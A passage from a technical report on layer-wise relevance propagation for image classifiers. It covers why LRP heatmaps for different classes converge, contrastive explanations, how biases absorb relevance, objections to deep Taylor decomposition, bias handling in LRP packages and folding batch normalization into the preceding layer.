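    (1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 1) / (1² + 0.9²) = 1.80 / 1.81 ≈ 0.99

and nobody could tell the resulting heatmaps apart by eye.

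LRP-0 gives exactly the same shares, because there are no negative weights for LRP-z+ to ignore. Neither explanation is wrong, since each logit consists mostly of evidence that the classes share, and only 0.1 of the 1.9 units distinguishes the two classes. Further dense layers usually increase the overlap. The relevance of each class first spreads over hidden neurons that contribute to several classes, and each of those neurons then spreads its share over all of its inputs.

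### Explaining a score difference

One repair is to explain the difference between two logits instead of a single logit. The difference is itself a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations:

    f_A − f_B = Σ_j a_j (w_jA − w_jB) + (b_A − b_B)

In the example, the new weights are (0.1, −0.1), and LRP-0 assigns (0.1, −0.1) to the two features. The first feature favours A and the second favours B by the same amount, so the scores tie. LRP-z+ would be a poor choice for this layer because it would discard the second feature.

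The easiest implementation sets the relevance of each neuron j in the last hidden layer to a_j (w_jA − w_jB) and continues downward with the usual rules. This avoids dividing by the score difference, which is zero here. Subtracting the heatmap for B from the heatmap for A gives the same result if the last layer uses LRP-0 and the plotting software has not yet rescaled the heatmaps, because every rule in the lower layers is linear in the relevance it receives.

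The resulting heatmap shows the evidence for A over B rather than all the evidence for A. A feature that raises both logits by 5 gets no relevance, even if the network could not recognise either class without it. A heatmap that explains "husky" against "wolf" may therefore be blank over most of the dog's body. The runner-up is usually the most informative choice for B, and the caption should name the class used. A pixel-flipping test of such a heatmap should track f_A − f_B, because the heatmap does not explain f_A alone.

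### Giving each class its own neurons

Rieger, Chormai and colleagues (2018), in *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, tried to reduce the overlap in the network itself. They hypothesized that all classes share a salient component of the representation, and that the network tells classes apart by small differences on it. This works well for prediction, but an explanation method that departs from the network's exact function, as LRP-z+ does, may show mainly the shared component.

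They tested this on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The CIFAR10 network had four convolutional layers, two rounds of max-pooling and several dense layers, and the other two networks were similar. Rieger and colleagues first trained each network normally, with all biases at zero or below, until the loss had stopped improving for eight epochs. This was the baseline. They then reserved every neuron in the dense layers for one class and fine-tuned the network in one of three ways:

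- Hard blocks set every weight between neurons of different classes to zero. The weight matrix becomes block-diagonal, and each class gets a separate pathway through the dense layers.
- The L1 version keeps these weights but adds their absolute values to the training loss, multiplied by a factor λ:

      loss = prediction error + λ Σ |w_ij|     over all i, j reserved for different classes

- The L1+ version penalizes only the positive weights between classes, since LRP-z+ ignores the negative ones.

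The choice λ = 1 was a heuristic. To measure how well the heatmaps separated the classes, Rieger and colleagues defined the expected cosine distance:

    ECD = E[ 1 − ⟨R_A, R_B⟩ / (‖R_A‖₂ · ‖R_B‖₂) ]

R_A is the heatmap for the true class and R_B is the heatmap for the class with the second-highest output. The average E is over the test images for which the network finds evidence for at least two classes. The distance is 0 for identical heatmaps and 1 for heatmaps without overlap. It is only about 0.006 for the two-feature example above.

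L1 regularization consistently raised the ECD for deep Taylor decomposition (LRP-z+ in the hidden layers) and for guided backpropagation. It had no significant effect on sensitivity analysis, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to that method's reliance on local changes in the output. The pattern held in experiments with other network configurations. One FashionMNIST image shows trousers with a flared outline like a dress's. The baseline network's heatmaps for "trousers" and "dress" were almost the same, whereas the regularized network's heatmaps concentrated on the gap between the legs for "trousers" and on the flared outline for "dress".

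The accuracy of the networks was as follows:

| Dataset | Unrestricted | L1 | L1+ | Hard blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 99.20% | 99.25% | 99.29% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.98% | 92.21% | 92.55% | 91.84% |
| CIFAR10 | 83.02% | 84.20% | 84.07% | 71.75% |

Hard blocks lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by more than 11 percentage points, probably because classes such as cats and dogs could no longer share intermediate features in the dense layers. The soft penalty did not lower accuracy. Its small gains over the baseline are only weak evidence of an improvement, because the regularized networks also had an extra round of training.

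A high ECD doesn't show that heatmaps are correct. Two unrelated patterns of positive and negative noise would have an ECD of about 1, so it makes sense to run pixel-flipping as well. All three datasets have only ten classes. With 1,000 classes and a dense layer of 4,096 neurons, equal blocks would contain about four neurons each, and it is unclear whether even the soft penalty would work at that scale.

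### Why LRP-z+ loses the class

The shares in the two-feature example can be written as a matrix, with one column for each class:

    Z = | 0.526  0.474 |
        | 0.474  0.526 |

Multiplying Z by the relevance above gives the relevance below. Now suppose there is another layer underneath with the same weights. One unit of relevance for each class then reaches the features as follows:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
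|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526, 0.474 | 0.474, 0.526 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.501, 0.499 | 0.499, 0.501 | 0.99998 |

Each layer divides the gap between the two features by 19. After a few more layers, the heatmap is the same whichever class the user picks.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, prove that this happens under quite general conditions. LRP-z+ multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries at every layer, so a whole backward pass is a product of such matrices. Their theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices of limited size that approach a limit. If the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles, the product converges to a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ. For any relevance vector v at the top,

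    C v = c (γᵀ v)

and γᵀv is a single number. The upper layers can then change only the strength and sign of the heatmap, while its pattern, c, is fixed.

The proof tracks the angles between the columns of the product. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with non-negative mixtures of the old ones. These mixtures lie inside the cone that the old columns span, so the widest angle between columns cannot grow. The smallest cosine between two columns, s_n, therefore never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, it must converge. If its limit were less than 1, infinitely many later matrices would each multiply s_n by a factor that exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, and s_n would eventually exceed 1. This step fails only for the matrices that the theorem excludes.

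Hard blocks give neurons of different classes columns with no nonzero rows in common. These columns are orthogonal, which prevents the classes from merging within the dense layers. In a 1 by 1 convolution, the columns for different positions are orthogonal, so features mix only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so they also mix positions, but more slowly than dense layers do.

A real network has a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. Using 200 validation images, they tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper network with skip connections) and a small CIFAR10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers. In one test, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two different random vectors, propagated both downward and recorded their cosine similarity at each layer, separately for every position in convolutional layers. A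 value near 1 means that the relevance at that layer barely depends on which random vector was used.

LRP-z+ reached a median similarity of more than 0.999999 even in the small network. LRP-αβ with α = 2 also converged, so including a fixed proportion of negative relevance is not enough to prevent convergence. With α = 5 it converged less on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisy. Neither LRP-0 nor DeepLIFT converged. DeepLIFT is a related method that explains changes from a reference input and allows positive and negative relevance to influence each other.

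Another test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. For the converging methods, the structural similarity between the two heatmaps was very close to 1, the value for identical images. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one VGG-16 example, the LRP-z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same, even though the photograph contained both animals.

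Binder and colleagues' objections to randomizing weights from the top down are weaker against these two tests, because both leave the trained weights unchanged. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) repeats the criticism, reporting that several methods with modified backward rules produce nearly identical maps after weight randomization. It proposes that such maps represent the input information the network used, rather than a score for each input. If so, an LRP-z+ heatmap could still show which parts of the input the network used as evidence, but it would not reliably show which class that evidence supports.

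### Keeping negative weights in the upper layers

The usual response to the rank-one result is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-z+ or LRP-γ in the convolutions, so that negative weights count in the layers where classes mix most. Sixt and colleagues tested a version of this on VGG-16, with LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ (α = 1 or 2) in the convolutions. The relevance no longer converged in the dense layers, and the heatmaps changed when the weights did, but convergence began again once the relevance reached the convolutions. The dense layers could make a region of the heatmap stronger or weaker, but they could not bring out different details within it.

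The same change did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. That network has only one dense layer, so LRP-0 applies to very little of the backward pass. Its last convolutions also work on a 7 by 7 grid, where a few successive 3 by 3 filters span the whole image.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, obtained a more encouraging result with LRP-ε in the dense layers and LRP-z+ in nearly all the convolutional layers. They joined four confidently classified photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, explained one class at a time, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell on the correct photograph. An even spread would score 25 percent. LRP scored high on both VGG19 and the very deep ResNet152, which shows that its heatmaps depended on the class being explained. In this configuration, it outperformed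 every other method in the comparison.

The two findings are compatible because, at convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues measured the similarity at each position separately. The mixture of features at a position can be fixed while the amount of relevance there still depends on the class, and that amount determines which photograph the heatmap highlights. Rao and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. Positive-only rules in the convolutions preserve the signs that the final layer assigned, so a good separation at that layer carries through to the pixels. They also warn that the heatmap then neglects negative contributions in the intermediate layers.

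A heatmap from such a mixture of rules can show whether the network used the dog or the cat. It is less reliable for showing which part of the dog distinguished one breed from another, because both breeds draw on the same positions. Explaining the score difference does not fully remove this limit. Sixt and colleagues make the same point about contrastive LRP, which subtracts a normalized heatmap for all other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. If the lower layers have converged to rank one, every heatmap is a multiple of the same pattern c, and so is the difference between any two.

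### Dropout and global pooling

Montavon and colleagues recommend dropout for the remaining dense layers, arguing that it aligns the learned filters better with actual features and limits relevance to the neurons that matter for the task. They offer no experiment to support this, and the opposite effect is also plausible, because a network that cannot rely on any single neuron during training may spread the same evidence over several. Training the network with and without dropout and comparing the ECD and pixel-flipping results would show whether dropout helps for a given task. Dropout is inactive when the trained network makes a prediction, so LRP can skip it.

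A more thorough change is to replace the stack of dense layers with global average pooling followed by one linear layer. The pooling step averages each feature over all N positions of the last convolutional layer, and the logit for class c becomes

    f_c = (1/N) Σ_p Σ_j a_pj w_jc + b_c

where a_pj is the activation of feature j at position p. LRP-0 gives each feature at each position the relevance a_pj w_jc / N. No hidden neurons stand between the classes and the feature map, so each position receives exactly what it contributed to the class, apart from the bias. In VGG-16, this design would also remove almost nine-tenths of the weights. It does require retraining, and since ResNet-50 already ends this way, the results above show that it cannot stop LRP-z+ from converging in the convolutions.

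### The loss that trains the final layer

Even with a single linear layer, the heatmap depends on how that layer was trained. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, froze the weights of pre-trained networks and trained only a new classification layer on top. They did this once with cross-entropy, the usual loss for a softmax classifier, and once with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. They then scored the heatmaps on image grids like those of Rao and colleagues. For ResNet-50 networks explained with LRP, the share of positive relevance on the correct image was:

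| Pre-training method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

The first three methods learn from images without labels, and CLIP learns from images paired with text. Within each row, the two networks differ only in the last layer. Binary cross-entropy also gave better results in pixel deletion, with predictions staying more stable as the least relevant pixels were removed. It changed accuracy only slightly in the vision transformers that Gairola and colleagues tested, between a gain of 0.4 and a loss of 1.2 percentage points.

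They explain that softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding the same vector Δw to the weights of every class raises all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities and the cross-entropy loss do not change. LRP, however, starts from one logit and uses its weights, so the heatmap changes. Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent layers for the same network. The LRP heatmaps from one placed 65.7 percent of their positive relevance on the correct image, and those from the other placed 11.9 percent. Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom, because raising the logits of the wrong classes increases the loss.

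In the two-feature example, subtracting 0.9 from all the weights turns (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) into (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Softmax still gives each class a probability of one half, but the cosine similarity of the two explanations falls from 0.99 to 0. The explanation of the score difference stays (0.1, −0.1).

Explaining a difference therefore also helps when a network was trained with cross-entropy and cannot be retrained. If there is no obvious class B, one can subtract the average weight vector of all classes from each class's weight vector, and do the same with the biases. The probabilities stay the same, and the heatmap explains how far the class's logit exceeds the average. LRP-0 or LRP-ε should handle this layer, since about half of the new weights may be negative.

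Gairola and colleagues also tested whether a deeper classifier on top of the frozen network improves the heatmaps. Two or three ordinary dense layers consistently worsened localization on the ImageNet grids, which supports the old advice to use few of them. However, they improved localization on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects per image. B-cos layers, which shrink a neuron's output when its input points in a different direction from its weights, improved both accuracy and localization. For the DINO network, replacing one linear layer with three B-cos layers raised accuracy from 70.6 to 73.1 percent and the grid score from 70 to 89 percent. Those heatmaps came from integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image, so the size of the gain may differ for LRP.

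## Bias terms and their signs

A bias adds the same constant to a neuron's sum for every image, so it contributes to the class score but doesn't belong to any pixel. A propagation rule can leave the bias's share of the relevance on the bias, but then the pixels' relevance scores no longer add up to the logit. It can instead redistribute that share to the neuron's inputs, which attributes a constant to the pixels. The harm from either choice depends on the sign of the bias.

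### Counting the bias or leaving it out

The neuron from the first worked example has contributions of 2, 2 and −1 from its inputs. A bias of +1 raises its output from 3 to 4, and a bias of −1 lowers it to 2. In the table, the neuron's relevance equals its output. "Counted" means the bias appears in the rule's denominator and keeps its share of the relevance.

| Rule | Bias +1, relevance 4 | Bias −1, relevance 2 |
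|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias counted | 2, 2, −1; bias 1 | 2, 2, −1; bias −1 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 2.67, 2.67, −1.33 | 1.33, 1.33, −0.67 |
| LRP-z+, bias counted | 1.6, 1.6, 0; bias 0.8 | 1, 1, 0; bias 0 |
| LRP-z+, bias left out | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

When LRP-0 includes the bias, the inputs receive 3 units in both columns, which is less than the neuron's relevance in the first column and more than its relevance in the second. Negative biases can therefore make the pixels' relevances add up to more than the logit without any software error.

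The last two rows agree for the negative bias because LRP-z+ drops every negative contribution, including the bias. In a network without positive biases, LRP-z+ therefore conserves relevance under either convention. LRP-αβ still depends on the convention. With α = 2, β = 1 and a bias of −1, it gives the inputs (2, 2, −2) if it leaves out the bias. If it includes the bias, the inputs receive (2, 2, −1) and the bias receives the other −1.

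Leaving out a positive bias is risky with LRP-0. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 1 and −2 and a bias of 3, so its output is 2. The inputs alone sum to −1, and dividing by this negative number gives shares of −2 and 4. The input that supported the neuron appears as evidence against the class, and the input that opposed it appears as strong support. If the inputs summed to −0.01, the shares would be about a hundred times larger. LRP-z+ avoids the problem and assigns shares of 2 and 0.

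This cannot happen when the bias is zero or negative, because the neuron then fires only if the sum of its inputs, s, exceeds |b|, which makes s positive. LRP-0 without the bias multiplies each contribution by (s − |b|)/s, a factor between 0 and 1 (2/3 in the table). The factor is small for neurons that barely fire, so it damps them as the ε in LRP-ε does, but without losing any relevance.

Leaving out a negative bias also removes a jump in the input's relevance when a neuron switches on. Suppose a neuron has one input and a bias of −1. When the input contributes 1.001, the output is 0.001, and LRP-0 with the bias counted assigns 1.001 to the input and −1 to the bias. When the input contributes 0.999, the neuron is off and both get zero. With the bias left out, the input gets 0.001 in the first case and zero in the second. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic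 Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that LRP-0 jumps in this way when a ReLU switches on, by an amount that depends on the contributions that cancel, while LRP-z+ stays continuous.

### Deriving LRP-z+ with a Taylor expansion

Montavon and colleagues give a more theoretical reason for keeping biases at zero or below. With such biases, they can derive LRP-z+ from deep Taylor decomposition.

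A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function from its value and slopes at a chosen point. It is exact if the function is linear between that point and the input. If the function is also zero at that point, which is then called a root point, the output is a sum of terms, one per input, each equal to the slope for that input times the input's change from the root point. These terms can serve as relevances. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this idea to one neuron at a time, from the output back to the input.

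The derivation starts by assuming that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a positive constant, R_k = a_k c_k. Relevance then behaves like a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights:

    R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk c_k + b_k c_k)

Next comes the search for a root point. Starting from the actual activations, the method shrinks all inputs with positive weights by the same fraction t and leaves the others unchanged:

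    ã_j = (1 − t) a_j     if w_jk > 0
    ã_j = a_j             otherwise

The search segment runs from t = 0, the actual activations, to t = 1, where all supporting inputs are gone. Along the way the neuron's sum falls by t Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik, and it reaches zero when

    t = a_k / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik

The share of input j is its slope times its change. Inserting t gives

    R(j←k) = w_jk c_k (a_j − ã_j) = R_k · a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik

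which is LRP-z+. Inputs with negative weights receive nothing because they did not move. (Pixels can be negative, so the first layer needs a different search segment.)

The example neuron has activations (1, 2, 1) and weights (2, 1, −1). With a bias of −1, t is 2/4 and the root point is (0.5, 1, 1). The contributions at that point are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1 and cancel the bias. The shares are 2 × 0.5 = 1, 1 × 1 = 1 and −1 × 0 = 0, as in the table.

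The condition on the bias ensures that the segment contains a root, which requires t ≤ 1. This holds when the negative contributions and the bias sum to zero or less, so a bias of zero or below guarantees it for every image. With a bias of +2, the example neuron's output would be 5 and t would be 1.25. The root point would then be (−0.25, −0.5, 1), and no ReLU layer can produce its two negative activations. A positive bias is harmless if the negative contributions offset it. With a bias of +1, for example, t is exactly 1 because the third input contributes −1.

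To continue into the next layer down, the relevance of neuron j must again be its activation times a constant. LRP-z+ gives R_j = a_j c_j, with

    c_j = Σ_k w⁺_jk · c_k · a_k / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik

This factor is never negative, but it varies because the activations a_k and a_i change with the image. Montavon and colleagues argue that it is approximately constant, since a_j affects it only through two nested sums.

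The accuracy of the approximation depends on the network. For the first input of the example neuron with a bias of −1, and with c_k = 1, the factor is 2 × 2/4 = 1. Passing relevance further down means finding a point where this input's activation is zero, while still treating its factor as 1. But if the activation fell to zero, the remaining contributions of 2, −1 and −1 would sum to 0, and the factor would also be 0. The output of a neuron with thousands of inputs would change much less if one input fell to zero. However, the search for such a point changes activations in the layer below, which usually alters many neurons in the layer above at once.

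### Whether negative biases make activations sparser

Montavon and colleagues' second, more intuitive argument is that negative biases make fewer neurons fire, so the relevance is divided among fewer neurons, since inactive ones receive none. For example, suppose four neurons have summed inputs of 3, 0.6, 0.2 and −1. Three of them fire without biases, but only the first fires if each has a bias of −1.

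The example keeps the weights fixed, but a network trained with negative biases can learn larger weights, so that just as many neurons fire as before. The recommendation also allows biases of zero, which do not raise the threshold. And a sparser set of active neurons doesn't necessarily give a more accurate heatmap, since each remaining neuron may still spread its relevance over thousands of inputs.

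Montavon and colleagues report no experiment for either argument. A direct test would train two copies of a network that differ only in the constraint on their biases. Counting the active neurons in each layer would show whether the constraint makes activations sparser, and pixel-flipping would show whether it improves the heatmaps. The experiments by Rieger and colleagues on separating classes cannot test either effect, because all their networks had biases of zero or below.

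### Objections to the theory

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines whether the theory supports the rules derived from it, starting with the bias condition. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the condition's main purpose in the original deep Taylor paper was to make the origin, where all inputs are zero, a root point of the network. They give a simple counterexample showing that the condition does not guarantee this.

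The simplest form of the counterexample is f(x) = max(0, x − 1). The function and its slope are both zero at the origin, so an expansion around the origin would predict an output of 0 at x = 2. The actual output there is 1, and the slope is 1. The origin is not a valid root point for x = 2 because the two points lie in different linear regions of the function.

This doesn't affect the single-neuron derivation above, because its root point, x = 1, is on the edge of the correct region. But it does make zero biases different from negative ones. As Montavon and colleagues note, every linear region of a ReLU network without biases extends to the origin, so a point very close to the origin is always a valid root. Negative biases break this property. Even without biases, the exact expansion around a point near the origin gives gradient × input, which is noisy in deep networks.

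The more serious objections concern networks with several layers. Sixt and Landgraf prove that applying the expansion layer by layer does not enlarge the set of valid root points. A root must stay in the region where the rest of the network, from that layer to the output, has the same gradient, and in a deep network these regions can be tiny. The factor c_k can be treated as constant only within such a region, and the LRP rules do not ensure that the root points lie there.

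They tested this on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and biases of zero or below. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the root points explicitly and compared the gradient at each root point with the gradient at the input. The gradients must be equal if both points are in the same region. For LRP-γ with γ = 1, they were equal for only 38.7 percent of the root points. The figures for LRP-0, LRP-z+ and a rule based on squared weights were also below 100 percent. With LRP-γ, 13.85 percent of the root points left the network's output unchanged, although a root point is supposed to remove what caused the output.

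An untrained network is enough to disprove a general claim, which was the aim, but it does not show how often the roots are invalid in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to be worse in such a classifier because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

They also show that the theory allows too many explanations. If the root points are the same for all inputs in a linear region, the result is essentially gradient × input, measured from the root point instead of from zero. If the root points move with the input, as they do for LRP-z+, their movement affects the relevances below. The theory places almost no limits on this movement, so a suitable choice of root points can justify practically any heatmap. Smooth activation functions would avoid the problem of small linear regions, but each layer would add a higher-order derivative, and nobody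 knows how these would behave in a deep network.

Sixt and Landgraf tested whether such problems matter in practice by repeating an experiment in which LRP-z+ had seemed to work very well. Their network, which answers questions about pictures of simple geometric objects, reached 93.47 percent accuracy. They compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere", and the two sets looked the same. Changing the question did move the relevance to other objects, which they attribute to the question entering in the middle of the network, where it affects the activations. LRP-z+ could therefore highlight the right object without showing why the network preferred one answer to another.

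Gibaru and Nyiri instead treat the rules as solutions to an optimization problem. Among all ways of passing relevance down that conserve the total, each rule is the only one whose proportions exactly match a chosen reference. For LRP-0, the reference is the full set of contributions a_j w_jk, and for LRP-z+ it is the positive ones. This makes the choice behind each rule explicit, but Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the user still has to choose the reference and that their theorem does not guarantee a faithful heatmap.

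The case for non-positive biases is therefore weaker than the original recommendation suggests. They guarantee a root point for each individual neuron, but they do not make the decomposition of a deep network valid. They also have arithmetic advantages that don't depend on the theory. LRP-z+ loses no relevance to them, and LRP-0 can leave them out without reversing any signs. The sparsity argument may also be right, but it needs to be tested experimentally.

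### How much relevance the biases of VGG-16 absorb

Gibaru and Nyiri measured the bias share in VGG-16 with its standard ImageNet weights. They gave each of its 13.6 million ReLU neurons and 1,000 outputs a bias node with a constant value of 1. Each rule divided the logit of the predicted class between the pixels and the bias nodes. The max-pooling layers sent all relevance to the largest activation in each window. They tested on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

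They measured faithfulness with a two-sided form of pixel-flipping, which blurs patches of 16 by 16 pixels once from most to least relevant and once in the opposite order. The area between the two score curves, called ABPC, is large if the first order lowers the score quickly and the second lowers it slowly. In a separate test on 200 photographs of cats and dogs, they measured the fraction of absolute relevance that fell on the animal.

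| Rule | Relevance on biases | Negative relevance in the heatmap | ABPC | Relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 74% |
| LRP-z+ | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 82% |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 86% |
| Activity-weighted αβ | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 79% |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 64% |
| Sinkhorn with negative contributions | 40% | 2% | 0.427 | 82% |
| Random heatmap | – | – | −0.001 | 58% |

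In the table's version of LRP-αβ, a neuron whose inputs all have the same sign passes all its relevance to them, which preserves the total. The activity-weighted version sets the weights separately for each neuron. A strongly active neuron sends most of its relevance to the inputs that raised its sum, and a weakly active neuron sends most to those that lowered it. All shares are positive, so the heatmaps cannot distinguish support from opposition. The Sinkhorn rules adjust the flow of relevance through the whole network at once and took 22 and 93 seconds per image, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for the other rules.

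For a logit of 20, a bias share of 16 percent would leave 16.8 units of relevance for the pixels, and a share of 92 percent would leave 1.6. Someone who checks the layer totals of an LRP-0 heatmap without knowing about the biases might suspect a bug. But in this experiment, the relevance assigned to the pixels and biases together matched the logit to within about one part in a million for every rule.

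Half of the relevance in LRP-0 heatmaps is negative, and the sign alternates from pixel to pixel, so the pixel relevances nearly cancel. The large bias share of LRP-0 therefore does not mean that the pixels had little effect on the prediction. Gibaru and Nyiri attribute the low ABPC to this cancellation within patches. Without biases, the pixel relevances would add up to the logit, but they could still alternate in sign.

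A small bias share does not mean that a heatmap is good. The basic Sinkhorn rule leaves the least relevance on the biases, yet it has the second-lowest ABPC. LRP-αβ leaves twice as much relevance on the biases as LRP-z+, but it has the same ABPC and puts more relevance on the animal. The bias share helps explain why relevance is missing from the total, but pixel-flipping is better for choosing a rule.

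Heatmaps with high ABPC values can still have the familiar weakness of barely changing with the class being explained. On 50 further photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri compared the heatmaps for the two highest-scoring classes. The rank correlation between the two heatmaps' pixel values rounded to 1.00 for every rule except LRP-0, where it was 0.76. Gibaru and Nyiri applied each rule to the whole network, including the dense layers, so these results don't cover the usual practice of mixing rules across layers.

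LRP-0 was also the least stable. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to 40 photographs barely changed the logits, but it typically switched 176 ReLU neurons on or off and changed which value was largest in 2,785 pooling windows. The LRP-0 heatmaps changed by 1.5 percent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 percent for LRP-z+ and the two αβ rules.

These results all come from one network with unrestricted biases, so they don't show whether retraining it with non-positive biases would improve its heatmaps. But the 16 percent share under LRP-z+ goes entirely to positive biases, so it would be zero in a network without positive biases.

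### Clipping, removing or reporting the biases

The mildest change to training is to set every positive bias back to zero after each update of the weights. In PyTorch, this takes a few lines:

    optimizer.step()
    with torch.no_grad():
        for layer in model.modules():
            if isinstance(layer, (nn.Conv2d, nn.Linear)) and layer.bias is not None:
                layer.bias.clamp_(max=0)

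Clipping positive biases to zero after training changes the predictions that the heatmaps are supposed to explain, so it is not a substitute for constraining them during training. The output layer of a softmax classifier is the one place where biases can be made zero or negative afterwards without changing the probabilities. Subtracting the largest output bias from all output biases does this, though it shifts the logits. Merging batch normalization into the neighbouring layers creates new biases, which may be positive even if the originals were not.

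Montavon and colleagues do not say how much the constraint reduces accuracy. The small networks of Rieger and colleagues learned their tasks under the constraint, but there was no version with unrestricted biases for comparison. Anyone who retrains a network to improve its heatmaps should also train a version with unrestricted biases, preferably with several random seeds, since a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point may be due to chance.

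A more drastic option is to train without any biases, by passing `bias=False` to each layer. Hesse and others studied networks of this kind in 2021. Their output scales linearly with the input:

    f(t·x) = t · f(x)     for t ≥ 0

Doubling all input values doubles every activation and every logit, so the predicted class stays the same. The relevances from LRP-0, LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and LRP-z+ also double, so the heatmap keeps its pattern. LRP-ε is an exception unless ε is doubled as well. If the software first subtracts the average colour, scaling the input changes the image's contrast.

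Without biases, an all-zero input gives every class a logit of zero, so the network cannot learn to assign such an image to an "empty" class. It also cannot use output biases to store how common each class is. If 95 percent of the training scans are healthy, for example, it must derive that expectation from the image. One compromise is to keep biases only in the output layer. The heatmap can then leave out just one known number, the chosen class's bias, and the caption can give it.

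If retraining isn't possible, the remaining option is to keep the network and report the bias share. The `propagate` function from the first part of the report's method needs only two changes for LRP-0 and LRP-z+:

    tmp.bias = change(layer.bias)            # instead of 0
    ...
    bias_relevance = (s * tmp.bias).sum()    # after s = R / z

In a convolution, every position in a channel has the same bias, so s must first be summed over all positions. The bias share is the sum of `bias_relevance` over all layers, divided by the logit.

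Positive and negative biases can cancel in this sum. For a logit of 10, if some biases hold 6 units of relevance and others hold −5, their net share is only 10 percent, although they hold 11 units in absolute terms. Reporting both the net share and the absolute total avoids understating how much relevance the biases hold.

DeepLIFT avoids the issue by explaining the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for a reference image. The bias is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the subtraction, as Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*. The example neuron with a bias of +1 outputs 4 for the actual inputs and 1 for inputs of zero, and the difference of 3 is the sum of the contributions 2, 2 and −1. However, the user must choose a suitable reference, and a different reference can produce a different heatmap.

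### A one-neuron test for LRP software

Two packages can give different heatmaps for the same network and the same nominal rule because they treat biases differently. Koenen and Wright found such a case when comparing innsight, their R package, with several Python packages. They generated 1,600 small untrained networks from 32 architectures, with and without biases, and ran 16 random inputs through each network. For LRP-αβ, innsight's results matched zennit's to within rounding error but differed substantially from iNNvestigate's, though only for networks with biases.

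Koenen and Wright traced the difference between innsight and iNNvestigate 2.0.2 with a network that has one input, one output, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25. For an input of 1, the output is 0.75. With α = 1, which is LRP-z+, innsight assigns the input a relevance of 0.75, and iNNvestigate assigns it 1. With α = 2, the results are 1.5 and 2. Koenen and Wright think iNNvestigate probably includes the negative bias in the positive part of the sum. The results fit this explanation, since 0.75 × 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.

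If that is the cause, restricting a network to non-positive biases would make the problem worse in this version of iNNvestigate. The neuron in the example receives 0.75 units of relevance and passes on 1, a third more. Ten successive layers with the same ratio would multiply the total by almost 18.

A practitioner can find out how a package treats biases by running LRP-z+ on this one-neuron network twice, with biases of −0.25 and +0.25:

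| Treatment of the bias | Relevance with bias −0.25 | Relevance with bias +0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Counted only if positive | 0.75 | 1 |
| Always counted in the positive part | 1 | 1 |

The first row corresponds to Montavon and colleagues' published code, which sets the bias to zero. The second corresponds to the bias nodes in the VGG-16 experiment. Koenen and Wright's result applies only to version 2.0.2 of iNNvestigate, so the test is worth repeating after a software update.

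## Preparing networks with batch normalization, skip connections or smooth activations

The propagation rules assume that a layer computes a weighted sum plus a bias, and that a ReLU then sets negative results to zero. Many image classifiers contain parts that break these assumptions. Batch normalization gives each channel its own scale and offset. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, and these two values can have opposite signs. Smooth activations such as GELU can return negative values, so a positive weight no longer guarantees a positive contribution.

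The usual remedy for batch normalization is canonization, which rewrites the trained network without changing its output. Skip connections and smooth activations mostly require changes to the backward pass instead.

### Folding batch normalization into the layer before it

During training, batch normalization standardizes each channel with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. (These have nothing to do with the parameters of LRP-γ and LRP-αβ.) After training, the network uses a stored mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the operation is the same for every image:

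    BN(y) = γ (y − μ) / σ + β

If y = w·a + b is the output of a convolution or dense layer, substituting it gives a single layer with new weights and a new bias:

    w′ = γ w / σ
    b′ = β + γ (b − μ) / σ

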